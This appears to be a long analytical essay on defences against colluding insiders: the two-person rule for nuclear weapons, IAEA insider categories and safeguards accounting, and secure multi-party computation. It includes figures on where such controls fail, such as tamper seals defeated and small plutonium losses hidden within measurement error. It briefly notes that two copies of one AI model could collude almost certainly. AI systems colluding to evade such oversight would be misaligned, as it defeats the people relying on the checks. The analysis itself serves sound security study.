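U.S. Air Force doctrine groups the two-person rule with reliability screening and permissive action links. In reliability screening, commanders and medical staff assess people before and while they work with nuclear weapons, and can suspend their access over problems such as drug use or erratic behaviour. A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code.

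Screening will miss some hostile people, and the two-person rule limits what they can do. The rule fails if two of them work together, so it depends on screening to keep them rare. It also works better if neither partner knows a quick way around the weapon's protections. The Department of Defense therefore bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, which includes scenarios for bypassing those protections, from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. The ban applies even though these people have passed demanding security checks.

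The department says that controls like the lock prevent or delay unauthorised use, which suggests that a thief with enough time and skill might get past them. Guards would then have to recover the weapon before the thief did so. The lock also depends on honest technicians to install and maintain it, and they work under the two-person rule.

Because the layers depend on one another, one failure can weaken several of them. For example, a corrupt official who certified two conspirators as reliable and put them on the same team would defeat both the screening and the two-person rule.

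### Who counts as an insider

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives governments non-binding advice on protecting nuclear sites. Its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) defines an insider as someone with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities or sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. Because the definition is based on what people could do, it covers directors, contractors and visiting inspectors who intend no harm.

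The 2008 edition defined an insider as an adversary with access. Bunn and Sagan objected in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that this definition left out people who do dangerous things without malice. The 2020 edition has a category for "unwitting" insiders, such as an employee who clicks on a disguised link.

The IAEA divides insiders who mean harm into three groups. Passive insiders only supply information. Active, non-violent insiders may steal material, open doors or disable alarms, but will probably stop if they are likely to be identified. Active, violent insiders will use force. Violent insiders are a problem for the two-person rule because they may kill their partner before the partner can report them.

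The published part of the design basis threat for US nuclear power plants includes an internal threat and an armed assault in which an insider helps the attackers by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the fight. The numbers are secret. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains that nuclear weapons facilities must defend against a larger threat than power plants, and that some lower-risk sites have no official threat to defend against. Bunn describes setting the threat as a political process that balances the cost to operators against the risk that society must accept.

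The IAEA treats collusion less thoroughly. It accepts that insiders may work together and wants sites to consider such scenarios where appropriate. But it acknowledges that writing enough of them is difficult, because people with different access, authority and knowledge can combine in so many ways. A site with 1,000 insiders has 499,500 possible pairs. The IAEA suggests instead evaluating the measures that hinder collusion, such as surveillance and dividing access. This is practical, but a site could have all those measures and still be vulnerable to a particular pair.

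According to Bunn and Sagan, many nuclear security systems are designed to protect against only one insider. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material, most respondents rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

### One pair in a million

Suppose that one person in 1,000 is hostile, and that managers form pairs at random. If p is the hostile fraction, the chance that both members of a pair are hostile is:

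p² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one pair in a million. Now suppose that a hostile senior member manages to recruit an honest junior partner 5% of the time. With r for the chance of recruitment, the chance of a wholly hostile pair becomes:

p × [p + (1 − p) × r] = 0.001 × 0.05095 ≈ 0.000051

This is 51 pairs in a million, about 50 times worse. If junior members can also recruit their seniors, the figure roughly doubles, to 101 in a million. In an organisation with 500 pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair are hostile then rises from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20.

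Recruitment also makes better screening less valuable. If the two members of a pair are hostile independently of each other, halving the number of hostile people cuts the risk by three-quarters. With recruitment, it cuts the risk by only about half, because most hostile pairs start with a single hostile person. For two copies of one AI model, r could be close to 1.

The IAEA warns that the two-person rule stops working if long friendship makes partners complacent, and it recommends rotating them. But rotation also gives a hostile person new partners to approach. If each approach has a 5% chance of success and nobody reports the failed ones, someone who approaches 14 partners has a better-than-even chance of recruiting at least one. Willingness to report a colleague matters a great deal, because if half of those who refuse also report the approach, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about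 one in ten, however many partners there are.

These figures are only illustrations. There seem to be no published measurements of p or r for people who handle nuclear weapons.

### How insiders have beaten such rules

At the Northern Bank in Belfast, two managers had to work together to open the vault. In 2004, thieves took two managers' families hostage and forced both men to help them steal about £26 million. (Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but he was acquitted.) Neither manager had to recruit the other, because the gang coerced both at once. This was a common-mode failure that no background check would have caught.

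Bunn and Sagan point out that the robbery and the assassination of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, both involved two insiders acting together. They use the robbery mainly to illustrate the limits of background checks, and the assassination to illustrate misplaced trust in the loyalty of staff. Two of Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her in 1984, after she had refused to move Sikh guards to the outer perimeter during a violent confrontation with Sikh separatists. Insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. In 1998, a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

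Other cases show how screening fails. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had worked there for years as a trusted employee. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, had worked at five US nuclear plants with unescorted access, though not to their vital areas. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently nobody did.

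Equipment also performs worse than its owners expect. Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal they tested, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections detecting it. Staff at a Russian institute switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the building next door kept triggering it, so everyone who worked there knew which day detection was weakest.

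An insider may also be able to watch the investigation. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether he was under suspicion.

Bunn and Sagan's cases show that insiders study the protections around them, and that organisations tend to ignore warnings that would cause trouble for a colleague. The cases were picked because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often two-person rules fail.

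### Sagan on adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make a site less secure and identified three ways adding people can backfire.

The first is a common-mode error. A second engine helps an aircraft survive the loss of the first, but each added engine might also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each added guard might be working for the attackers. If one recruit in 1,000 is hostile, a force of 20 has about a 2% chance of including at least one hostile guard.

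The second is social shirking. People try less hard when they believe somebody else will deal with a problem, and they may take their colleagues' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The third is overcompensation, where managers who feel better protected take on riskier activities and cancel out the extra safety.

Bunn replied that the argument depends on how strong these effects are, and that nobody had public data on this. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards accomplish nothing. Bunn also started at 75%, but had each additional guard lower everyone's effectiveness by either 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard stops an attack, if guards succeed or fail independently.

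| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The best force has two guards in the first column, while adding more guards keeps helping in the last. Bunn considers the first version less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people running them evidently do not think each guard has become useless.

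Bunn also argues that a larger guard force can better withstand a traitor. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among 20 probably would not. A small force may also have too few people for a two-person rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. If each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, adding a third would make a wholly hostile team 1,000 times less likely. If a hostile leader has a 5% chance of recruiting each of the others, adding a third makes it only about 20 times less likely.

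*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test Sagan's three effects. Common-mode error reduced security as the guard force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone did not backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. In an earlier version of the simulation, the organisation hired more guards without expanding its ability to supervise them. Security improved at first but declined before reaching the target, and managers responded by hiring still more guards. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but its results depend on assumptions about infiltration and effort that nobody has measured.

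The argument is most persuasive as a warning that the extra people may themselves be insider threats. According to a database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The second person in a two-person team is also a potential insider, but the first person is watching them, while an extra guard on a solo patrol has no partner watching.

### Sabotage at Doel 4

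On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp in Belgium, and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from its steam turbine. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. No radiation escaped, but the damage kept the reactor out of service until December and cost the operator, Electrabel, more than €100 million by most estimates. Investigators treated the act as sabotage by someone with access to the plant, but did not publicly identify a culprit even after years of inquiry.

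The investigation also drew attention to a contractor who had passed a security check and inspected welds at Doel before leaving for Syria in 2012 to join jihadist fighters. He left long before the sabotage, so he was not responsible for it, but the screening had let in both him and the saboteur.

Electrabel and the Belgian regulator responded by adding cameras, tightening access control and requiring people to enter certain sensitive areas in pairs. Before the sabotage, one person could reach the valve and open it unseen. A partner might have prevented this or at least been able to name the culprit, and the IAEA expects most non-violent insiders to stop when they are likely to be identified.

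Deciding what to protect was part of the difficulty. The IAEA advises sites to identify sabotage targets by the radiation an attack could release. A turbine's oil supply ranks low by that measure, and the reactor shut down automatically and safely when the turbine lost its oil. Ordinary safety engineering therefore protected the public from a hostile insider, even though it was not designed with one in mind. A saboteur who understood the reactor's safety systems and wanted to harm people rather than the company might have tampered with a more dangerous valve.

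### Germanwings and the locked cockpit

Airliners normally carry two pilots, partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and flew the Airbus A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

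Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew members could request entry with an emergency code in case the pilots were unconscious, but someone inside could refuse, in case a hijacker had forced a crew member to reveal it. The designers had assumed that whoever was in the cockpit could be trusted. The captain tried to break the door down but could not.

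Three days later, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, including at least one qualified pilot. US airlines already did something similar by having a flight attendant enter the cockpit when one pilot left.

The cockpit rule is weaker than the rule for nuclear weapons. A flight attendant generally cannot tell a wrong autopilot setting from a right one, and a pilot determined to crash could overpower the attendant or act too quickly for the attendant to intervene. But the attendant's job is easier than a weapons technician's. Opening the door to let the other pilot back in might be enough, and a pilot planning suicide may be less willing to go through with it when someone else is present.

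In 2016, EASA replaced its two-person recommendation with advice that each airline assess the risk and decide for itself. Airlines were to consider how they screened pilots, how stable the pilots' employment was, whether pilots could get psychological support, and how well management dealt with psychological and social problems. Airlines that kept the rule were also to consider the risks it introduced. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, arguing that it did not improve safety because it kept the cockpit door open longer and gave more people access to the cockpit.

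This is Sagan's first argument applied to an aircraft. The rule protects against a hostile pilot, but it puts another person next to the controls and gives a hijacker more chances to get through the cockpit door. Whether it helps on balance depends on how common each kind of attacker is, and both are so rare that an airline has almost no data of its own. The Germanwings crash had a precedent in November 2013, when a Mozambican captain locked out the co-pilot and crashed a plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

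European regulators put more weight on screening and support instead. New rules required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to give them access to peer support from trained colleagues. This is a reasonable response to mental illness, but it strengthens the same kind of safeguard that had failed in the Germanwings case. The co-pilot had a known history of depression and had hidden a new episode from the airline. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, and nobody told his employer. A two-person rule does not depend on identifying such a pilot in advance.

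### Did anyone demonstrate a probability?

Nuclear authorities have written down, at least in outline, what the adversary can do. The detailed US description is secret, including the number of colluding insiders, which outsiders would most like to know. In 2016, EASA gave airlines a list of factors to consider, but the list doesn't state what a hostile pilot can do.

The two-person rule works if one partner is honest, competent, attentive and able to raise the alarm in time, but it fails against collusion, coercion of both partners and sudden violence. Any argument that relies on the rule therefore needs a probability that these will not happen, and apparently nobody has publicly demonstrated one. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), reports that US nuclear weapons have to meet qualitative and quantitative risk criteria, but that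 most of the details are classified. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended against relying on probabilistic risk assessment to improve security at US nuclear weapons sites. Rowan also warns against multiplying the probabilities of dependent events, as the one-in-a-million calculation does.

The historical record is also too short to establish the annual chance of an unauthorised nuclear launch. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon without authority in about 80 years. If the risk were constant, that record would rule out only an annual chance above roughly 4%, with 95% confidence. The true chance is probably much lower, but that estimate rests on judgements about people and procedures.

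Government inspectors can check some of those judgements, but outsiders without clearance can check much less. Inspectors can watch a team at work, examine training records and stage mock attacks. But the people they are testing sometimes handle the evidence. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, managers at the guard contractor told guards in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors that registered hits on them. The contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in such exercises, according to Bunn and Sagan.

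In both fields, someone accepts the remaining risk. The Department of Defense expects its senior commanders to report on the operational risks being accepted, and it sends regular reports on surety to the president or Congress. In aviation, EASA let airlines decide whether to keep two people in the cockpit, though passengers bear most of the risk and rarely see the airlines' risk assessments.

The public argument for the two-person rule is incomplete because it lacks a demonstrated probability of collusion. It also depends on people having separate motives and on most of them being honest. Even so, US forces may not handle a nuclear weapon without measures against an internal adversary, which disproves the claim that no field requires assurance against one.

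## Accounting for nuclear material when the plant operator is a suspect

Unlike a two-person rule, which fails if both people are hostile, nuclear material accounting can still work when everyone at a plant is hostile, because inspectors measure the material instead of trusting the staff. If the books show 100 kg of plutonium and inspectors can find only 92 kg, the staff must account for the missing 8 kg even if they all tell the same story.

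National regulators use accounting to catch employees who steal nuclear material. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not secretly taking material for weapons, which it calls diversion. It calls these checks safeguards. A state that diverts material could order the plant's managers, guards and accountants to help hide the diversion.

### US rules against theft by staff

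US companies that hold weapons-usable material must screen their staff and be able to detect theft. The US federal regulation *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* applies to sites with at least five "formula kilograms", which means 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve each company's accounting system. The system must be able to detect false records by any one employee, however senior, and collusion between someone with accounting duties and someone with a role in both accounting and physical security.

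Although *Nuclear material control and accounting for special nuclear material of moderate strategic significance* governs less dangerous holdings, it covers more kinds of conspiracy. It applies to a conspiracy between any two people if at least one has authorised access to the material. Neither rule mentions three conspirators.

Companies with larger holdings must divide the work so that each person or unit acts as a check on others, and must keep the accountants independent of production. They must have at least a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of five formula kilograms from a production process, within three working days for the most sensitive material. For items in storage, the required chance is 99%, with deadlines of up to 60 days. If the accounts suggest a loss of that size, the company must tell the NRC within 24 hours and normally stop the processing involved.

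This rule requires an ordinary commercial industry to provide assurance against insiders, and it includes the kind of numbers that the two-person rule lacks. But it excludes reprocessing plants, where accounting is hardest.

### The material balance

Accountants draw a boundary around part of a plant and compare the books with a stocktaking. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

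MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg, so its books show 60 kg. If the staff find only 57 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

In a store of sealed containers, the MUF should be zero. It is almost never zero in a "bulk" plant, which handles material as liquid or powder, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the insides of the equipment, where it is hard to measure. The MUF can even be negative, which means that more material was measured than the plant's records show.

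The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes two main ways to hide a diversion. The operator can take material and leave the books unchanged, so that they list plutonium that is no longer there. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring the containers. Alternatively, the operator can let the loss show up as material unaccounted for (MUF) and hope that inspectors blame measurement error. Inspectors have to decide whether the MUF is too large for that explanation.

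### What the IAEA tries to detect

The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for unavoidable losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, so the figure is not especially cautious.

Inspectors also have to detect diversion in time. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the IAEA's detection goals as one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The IAEA may relax these goals in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. But it estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, or plutonium oxide in one to three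 weeks. Inspectors could therefore meet the one-month goal and still be too late to stop a state from making the components.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a diversion of a given size. When the IAEA plans how many items to sample, it commonly aims for 20%, 50% or 90%. It must also choose a false alarm probability, the chance that its tests indicate a loss when nothing is missing.

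### How many containers to check

Suppose a store holds N containers with equal amounts of plutonium, and the operator has to empty r of them to obtain a significant quantity. An inspector chooses n containers at random and measures them. Any particular empty container escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that all r escape is approximately:

(1 − n/N)^r

If the inspector is willing to accept a chance b of missing them all, setting this expression equal to b and solving for n gives:

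n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

For 100 containers of 1 kg each and a goal of 8 kg, r is 8. With b = 0.1:

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)) ≈ 25.01

The inspector rounds up and checks 26 containers. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula is an approximation. It is slightly conservative here, since the exact chance of missing all eight empty containers is about 8%.

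Passing this inspection is evidence of honesty. An honest operator passes every time (if the instruments work), while one who has emptied eight containers passes less than one time in ten. If the inspector put the chance of diversion at one in ten beforehand, a pass lowers it to about one in 90 or lower. Acting innocent does not help the operator, because the chance of passing depends on a random choice the inspector makes after the containers have been emptied. An operator who knew the choice in advance would pass every time.

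An operator might exploit weaknesses in the formula. It assumes that every container holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines this assumption. If a few of the 100 containers held 2 kg, the operator could empty four of those, and the inspector would need to check 44 containers for the same assurance. The operator might instead take 80 g from every container. Every container in the sample would then be short, but by only 8%, which a quick check might miss. So the IAEA splits its sample between quick checks on many containers and precise measurements on a few.

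### Measurement error at large plants

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. While the plutonium is in tanks and pipes, inspectors have no containers to sample and must rely on the material unaccounted for (MUF).

Let σ be the measurement error in the MUF (one standard deviation), and assume that errors follow a normal distribution. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors set the alarm at 1.645σ. To have a 95% chance of setting it off, a real loss must be another 1.645σ above that level. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore:

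1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

For inspectors to reliably detect a loss of 8 kg, the standard deviation of the measurement error in the material balance, σ, can be at most about 2.4 kg. A large plant might process 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and an error of 1% on that is 80 kg. With one balance a year, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 263 kg or more. A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing, so an annual balance that raises no alarm is almost no evidence that the 8 kg is still there.

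Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington pressure group. According to Lyman, Miller calculated a threshold of 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large reprocessing plants. The IAEA had more or less conceded this by judging such plants against a looser target, based on what their measurements could detect. Some people saw its later decision to stop using that target as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suggests it could also have hidden an embarrassing number.

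The 1% figure dates from the 1970s, although the IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists it as the expected error for plutonium reprocessing. A modern plant might do better, but even an error of 0.3% would leave a threshold of about 79 kg. Lowering the threshold to 8 kg with annual balances would require an error of 0.03%.

A plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan shows how long such doubts can last. By 1994, its MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator said the plutonium was stuck inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled powder. Its equipment for measuring this plutonium had an official error of 10% according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, or about 15% according to Lyman. Either way, the uncertainty was around a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute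 public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced in late 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. The plutonium apparently had been in the boxes, but inspectors had been unable to confirm this for years.

### Shorter balances, seals and cameras

Miller suggested closing the balance every week as a partial remedy. With 50 working weeks a year, the plant would process 160 kg between balances, and a 1% error would be 1.6 kg, below the 2.4 kg limit. Hakkila, Markin and Mullen, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also wrote that large bulk plants need frequent balances to meet the IAEA's timeliness goals.

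A full stocktaking takes about a week, so operators have to estimate the plutonium in the equipment while the plant is running. This method, called near-real-time accountancy, adds errors. Suppose the equipment holds 250 kg and the operator measures this to within 1% at the start and end of the week. If the errors are independent, σ rises to about 3.9 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 13 kg.

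Gradual theft is harder to detect. Someone who took 160 g a week would have 8 kg after 50 weeks, but each week's theft would be only a tenth of the 1.6 kg error. Inspectors can add up the weekly results. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 11 kg for the year and a threshold of about 37 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument may be wrong in the same direction every week, which would push the total error back towards 80 kg. As with flight computers, the calculation assumes independence.

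Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. Fifty tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce two or three. Lyman thinks plants should tolerate more false alarms, as airports do, given what a missed diversion could lead to.

The Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England was supposed to have this kind of accounting already. In 2001, its operator, BNFL, and the European inspectorate, Euratom, described the system as fully operational. Four years later, BNFL disclosed that a pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, which is more than 20 significant quantities. The accountants did find the first sign of the loss, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning, but it had gone unnoticed for about eight months even though nobody was trying to hide it.

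Seals and cameras answer Miller better, because they don't depend on measuring the plutonium so precisely. Once inspectors have measured a container, they don't have to measure it again as long as its seal is intact. Cameras show whether anyone has moved it. Radiation detectors can cover the exits, since a diverter whose theft is too small to show up in the accounts still has to get the plutonium out of the building.

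It is difficult to say how much protection this adds. The IAEA has its equipment assessed for vulnerabilities, which is sensible because seals have done badly in tests. A broken seal or failed camera does not prove that material is missing. The IAEA settles such cases by measuring the material again, which brings back the original problem if the material is hard to measure. Automation may make this worse because remote handling can leave inspectors with less access to the material (IAEA Bulletin, 1990).

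### Why inspectors bring their own instruments

Inspectors can't trust a container's measured weight if the operator has tampered with the scale. The IAEA therefore uses instruments designed to reveal tampering, authenticates their data, and sends samples to its own laboratories. Authentication is meant to prevent anyone from replaying old readings as if they were current, a trick attributed to Stuxnet. The IAEA also tests the operator's measurements by supplying standards whose contents it knows.

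The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with the plant operator. Lyman complains that cost and convenience led it to share an analytical laboratory with the operator at Rokkasho, which creates an opportunity for tampering.

Inspectors also try to be unpredictable. At fuel fabrication plants, operators submit records to an electronic "mailbox" before they know whether an inspection is coming. The IAEA can then arrive at short notice on a randomly chosen day and compare the material with the records the operator has already committed to. Election audits work similarly when officials commit to their results before auditors draw a random sample of ballots. The IAEA's statistics manual includes game theory results on sample sizes, which suit the problem because the operator is also choosing a strategy.

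A state with several plants can also lend plutonium from one plant to another for the duration of an inspection, so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA counters this by inspecting both plants at the same time, or close to it.

### How far the argument closes

The IAEA explicitly assumes a much stronger adversary than aircraft designers and weapons custodians do. This adversary may control everyone at the plant, forge records, substitute dummy fuel and obstruct inspectors. Safeguards therefore do not require an honest majority, unlike a vote among flight computers. They do, however, depend on knowing what the adversary wants. Inspectors can look for 8 kg of missing plutonium, but without that knowledge they would have little to measure, so this case does not refute the critics' narrowest claim, about parts whose aims are unknown.

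For stored containers, the operator cannot influence the inspectors' stated probability of catching a diversion, provided that their instruments can detect the shortage. At a large reprocessing plant, accounting alone cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors must also rely on seals and cameras, and nobody seems to have published a convincing figure for how well these compensate for the limits of accounting. The IAEA also relies on deterrence, which it describes as essentially impossible to quantify.

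The inspectors are outsiders and can check a good deal without trusting the operator. Yet the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho said the most important factor in its success was full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator. Lyman replies that such a system would probably fail against an uncooperative state, which is the case that matters most. The IAEA can treat obstruction as a warning sign, but the dispute at Tokai ended only after it was publicized.

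In the United States, the NRC accepts the remaining risk when it approves a company's system, and the required detection probabilities are public. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance, but its annual conclusions are less informative. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, quotes the IAEA's conclusion that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities" in 2024. The conclusion gives no probability or quantity, so a government could not tell from it how large a diversion the inspectors might have missed.

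## Cryptographic proofs against dishonest participants

Unlike nuclear inspectors, cryptographers often don't know what a cheat wants, so they try to prove that a system is secure whatever the cheat's goal is. The most relevant example is secure multi-party computation, a set of methods that let people compute a joint result from their private information even if some of them cheat.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council used secure computation in 2017 to measure the gap between men's and women's pay across 166,705 employees at 114 companies. The companies would not hand over their raw data, but secure computation let them contribute to the statistics without showing anybody their payrolls.

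### Replacing a trusted referee

The problem would be easy if everyone trusted the same referee, who could take each participant's input privately, compute the result and announce it. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) describes a version of poker in which players may know whether their combined hands would make a royal flush. Dealing physical cards so that players learn only this seems hard, but a referee could look at every hand and answer yes or no. Goldreich and colleagues wanted players to get the same result without a referee by following a protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages.

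A passive adversary follows the protocol but tries to work out other participants' secrets from the messages. A malicious adversary may do anything computationally feasible except look inside an honest participant's computer. Malicious participants can secretly cooperate, and an honest participant can turn malicious partway through the protocol.

Cryptographers could define security as a list of requirements, such as "nobody learns another person's input" and "the result is correct", but they might leave one out. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, some encryption schemes would let a cheat turn an encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without being able to read either. The cheat would then outbid the first bidder even though the first bid stayed private.

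Today, a protocol is usually considered secure if cheats can achieve no more in it than they could if a trusted referee did the computation. With a referee, a bidder has to submit a bid before learning anything about the other bids, so the $101 trick is impossible. A secure protocol must therefore prevent the trick too, even if its designer never thought of it.

To make this exact, imagine a judge who receives everyone's outputs, including whatever the cheats have worked out, and has to guess whether they came from the protocol or from the referee. Let k be the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the keys. For every cheat in the protocol there must be a cheat in the referee's world such that, for any judge with feasible computing power:

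|P(judge says "protocol" | protocol) − P(judge says "protocol" | referee)| < 1/k^c

This must hold for every constant c once k is large enough, so lengthening the keys makes the two situations impossible to tell apart in practice.

### Correcting a false share

*Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) builds its protocol on secret sharing. Suppose a dealer wants to divide the secret 5 among four people so that nobody can read it alone. The dealer picks a random line that passes through 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 2x, and gives each person one point on it. At x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the shares are 7, 9, 11 and 13.

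Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. (In practice, people do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, since ordinary whole numbers would give some hints.)

Now suppose that the third person reports 20 instead of 11. Each pair of reports gives a line:

| Reports used | Line | Secret | Does another report fit? |
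| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any two of 1, 2 and 4 | 5 + 2x | 5 | Yes, the remaining one of the three |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 + 6.5x | 0.5 | No |
| 2 and 3 | −13 + 11x | −13 | No |
| 3 and 4 | 41 − 7x | 41 | No |

Only one line passes through three of the four points, so the secret is 5 and the third person's report was false. No other lie would have worked, because any three reports include at least two honest ones, and two honest points determine the true line.

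With only three people, the reports would be 7, 9 and 20. Each pair would give a different line, so the group would know that somebody had lied but not who. In general, correcting t false shares while hiding the secret from any t people takes 3t + 1 people, the same as the number of computers an aircraft needs to tolerate t Byzantine faults.

People can also compute with secrets they cannot read. Suppose somebody else shares the secret 3 on the line 3 + 4x, giving out 7, 11, 15 and 19. If each person adds their two shares, the totals are 14, 20, 26 and 32, which lie on the line 8 + 6x. The group can publish these totals and learn that the secrets add up to 8, without learning that they were 5 and 3. Multiplication needs extra rounds of messages, because multiplying two lines gives a curve, which takes more points to determine. The method works for any calculation, since programmers can build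 every calculation from additions and multiplications.

The dealer might also be dishonest and hand out shares that do not lie on a line. *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, 1988) has the dealer also share a second, random secret. Another participant then flips a coin to decide whether the dealer must reveal the second set of shares or the sums of the corresponding shares in the two sets. Neither reveals the original secret. If the original shares do not lie on a line, the second set and the sums cannot both lie on lines, so there is a 50% chance that the dealer must reveal a bad set. After 20 such rounds with honest participants flipping the coin, a cheating dealer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. The dealer has to commit to the shares before the coin is flipped, just as a cheat has to commit before a nuclear inspector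 chooses containers at random.

### How many participants can cheat

Ben-Or and colleagues and Chaum and colleagues independently proved that participants can jointly carry out any calculation as long as fewer than a third of them are corrupt. Both groups assume that each pair of participants can communicate privately, but neither limits the adversary's computing power. Chaum and colleagues allow a tiny chance of error, which Ben-Or and colleagues do not.

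Goldreich and colleagues had shown a year earlier that the limit rises to a half if trapdoor functions exist. A trapdoor function is easy to compute but hard to reverse without secret information, and much of internet security depends on such functions. In their protocol, participants first commit to their inputs and to random numbers, then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each message. The proof convinces the others that the message follows the rules but reveals nothing else. A malicious participant can then do no more harm than a passive one, except by refusing to continue. If someone refuses, a majority can reconstruct that person's input and finish the calculation. This is safe only if the cheaters are not a majority, because a majority could reconstruct everyone else's input too.

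Beaver, in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors*, reached the same limit of a half without unproven cryptographic assumptions, by giving participants a broadcast channel on which everyone is certain to hear the same message. Protocols also exist for any number of cheats, but they offer a weaker guarantee. For a group of ten, the limits work out as follows:

| Most cheats in a group of ten | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
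| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Private channels | Inputs stay private, and everyone honest gets the correct result |
| 4 | A broadcast channel, with either private channels or trapdoor functions | The same |
| 9 | A hard mathematical problem | Inputs stay private and any result is correct, but cheats can learn it and then stop the others from getting it |

In the last row, a single honest participant keeps some protection even when all the others conspire, which is not true in a vote among flight computers.

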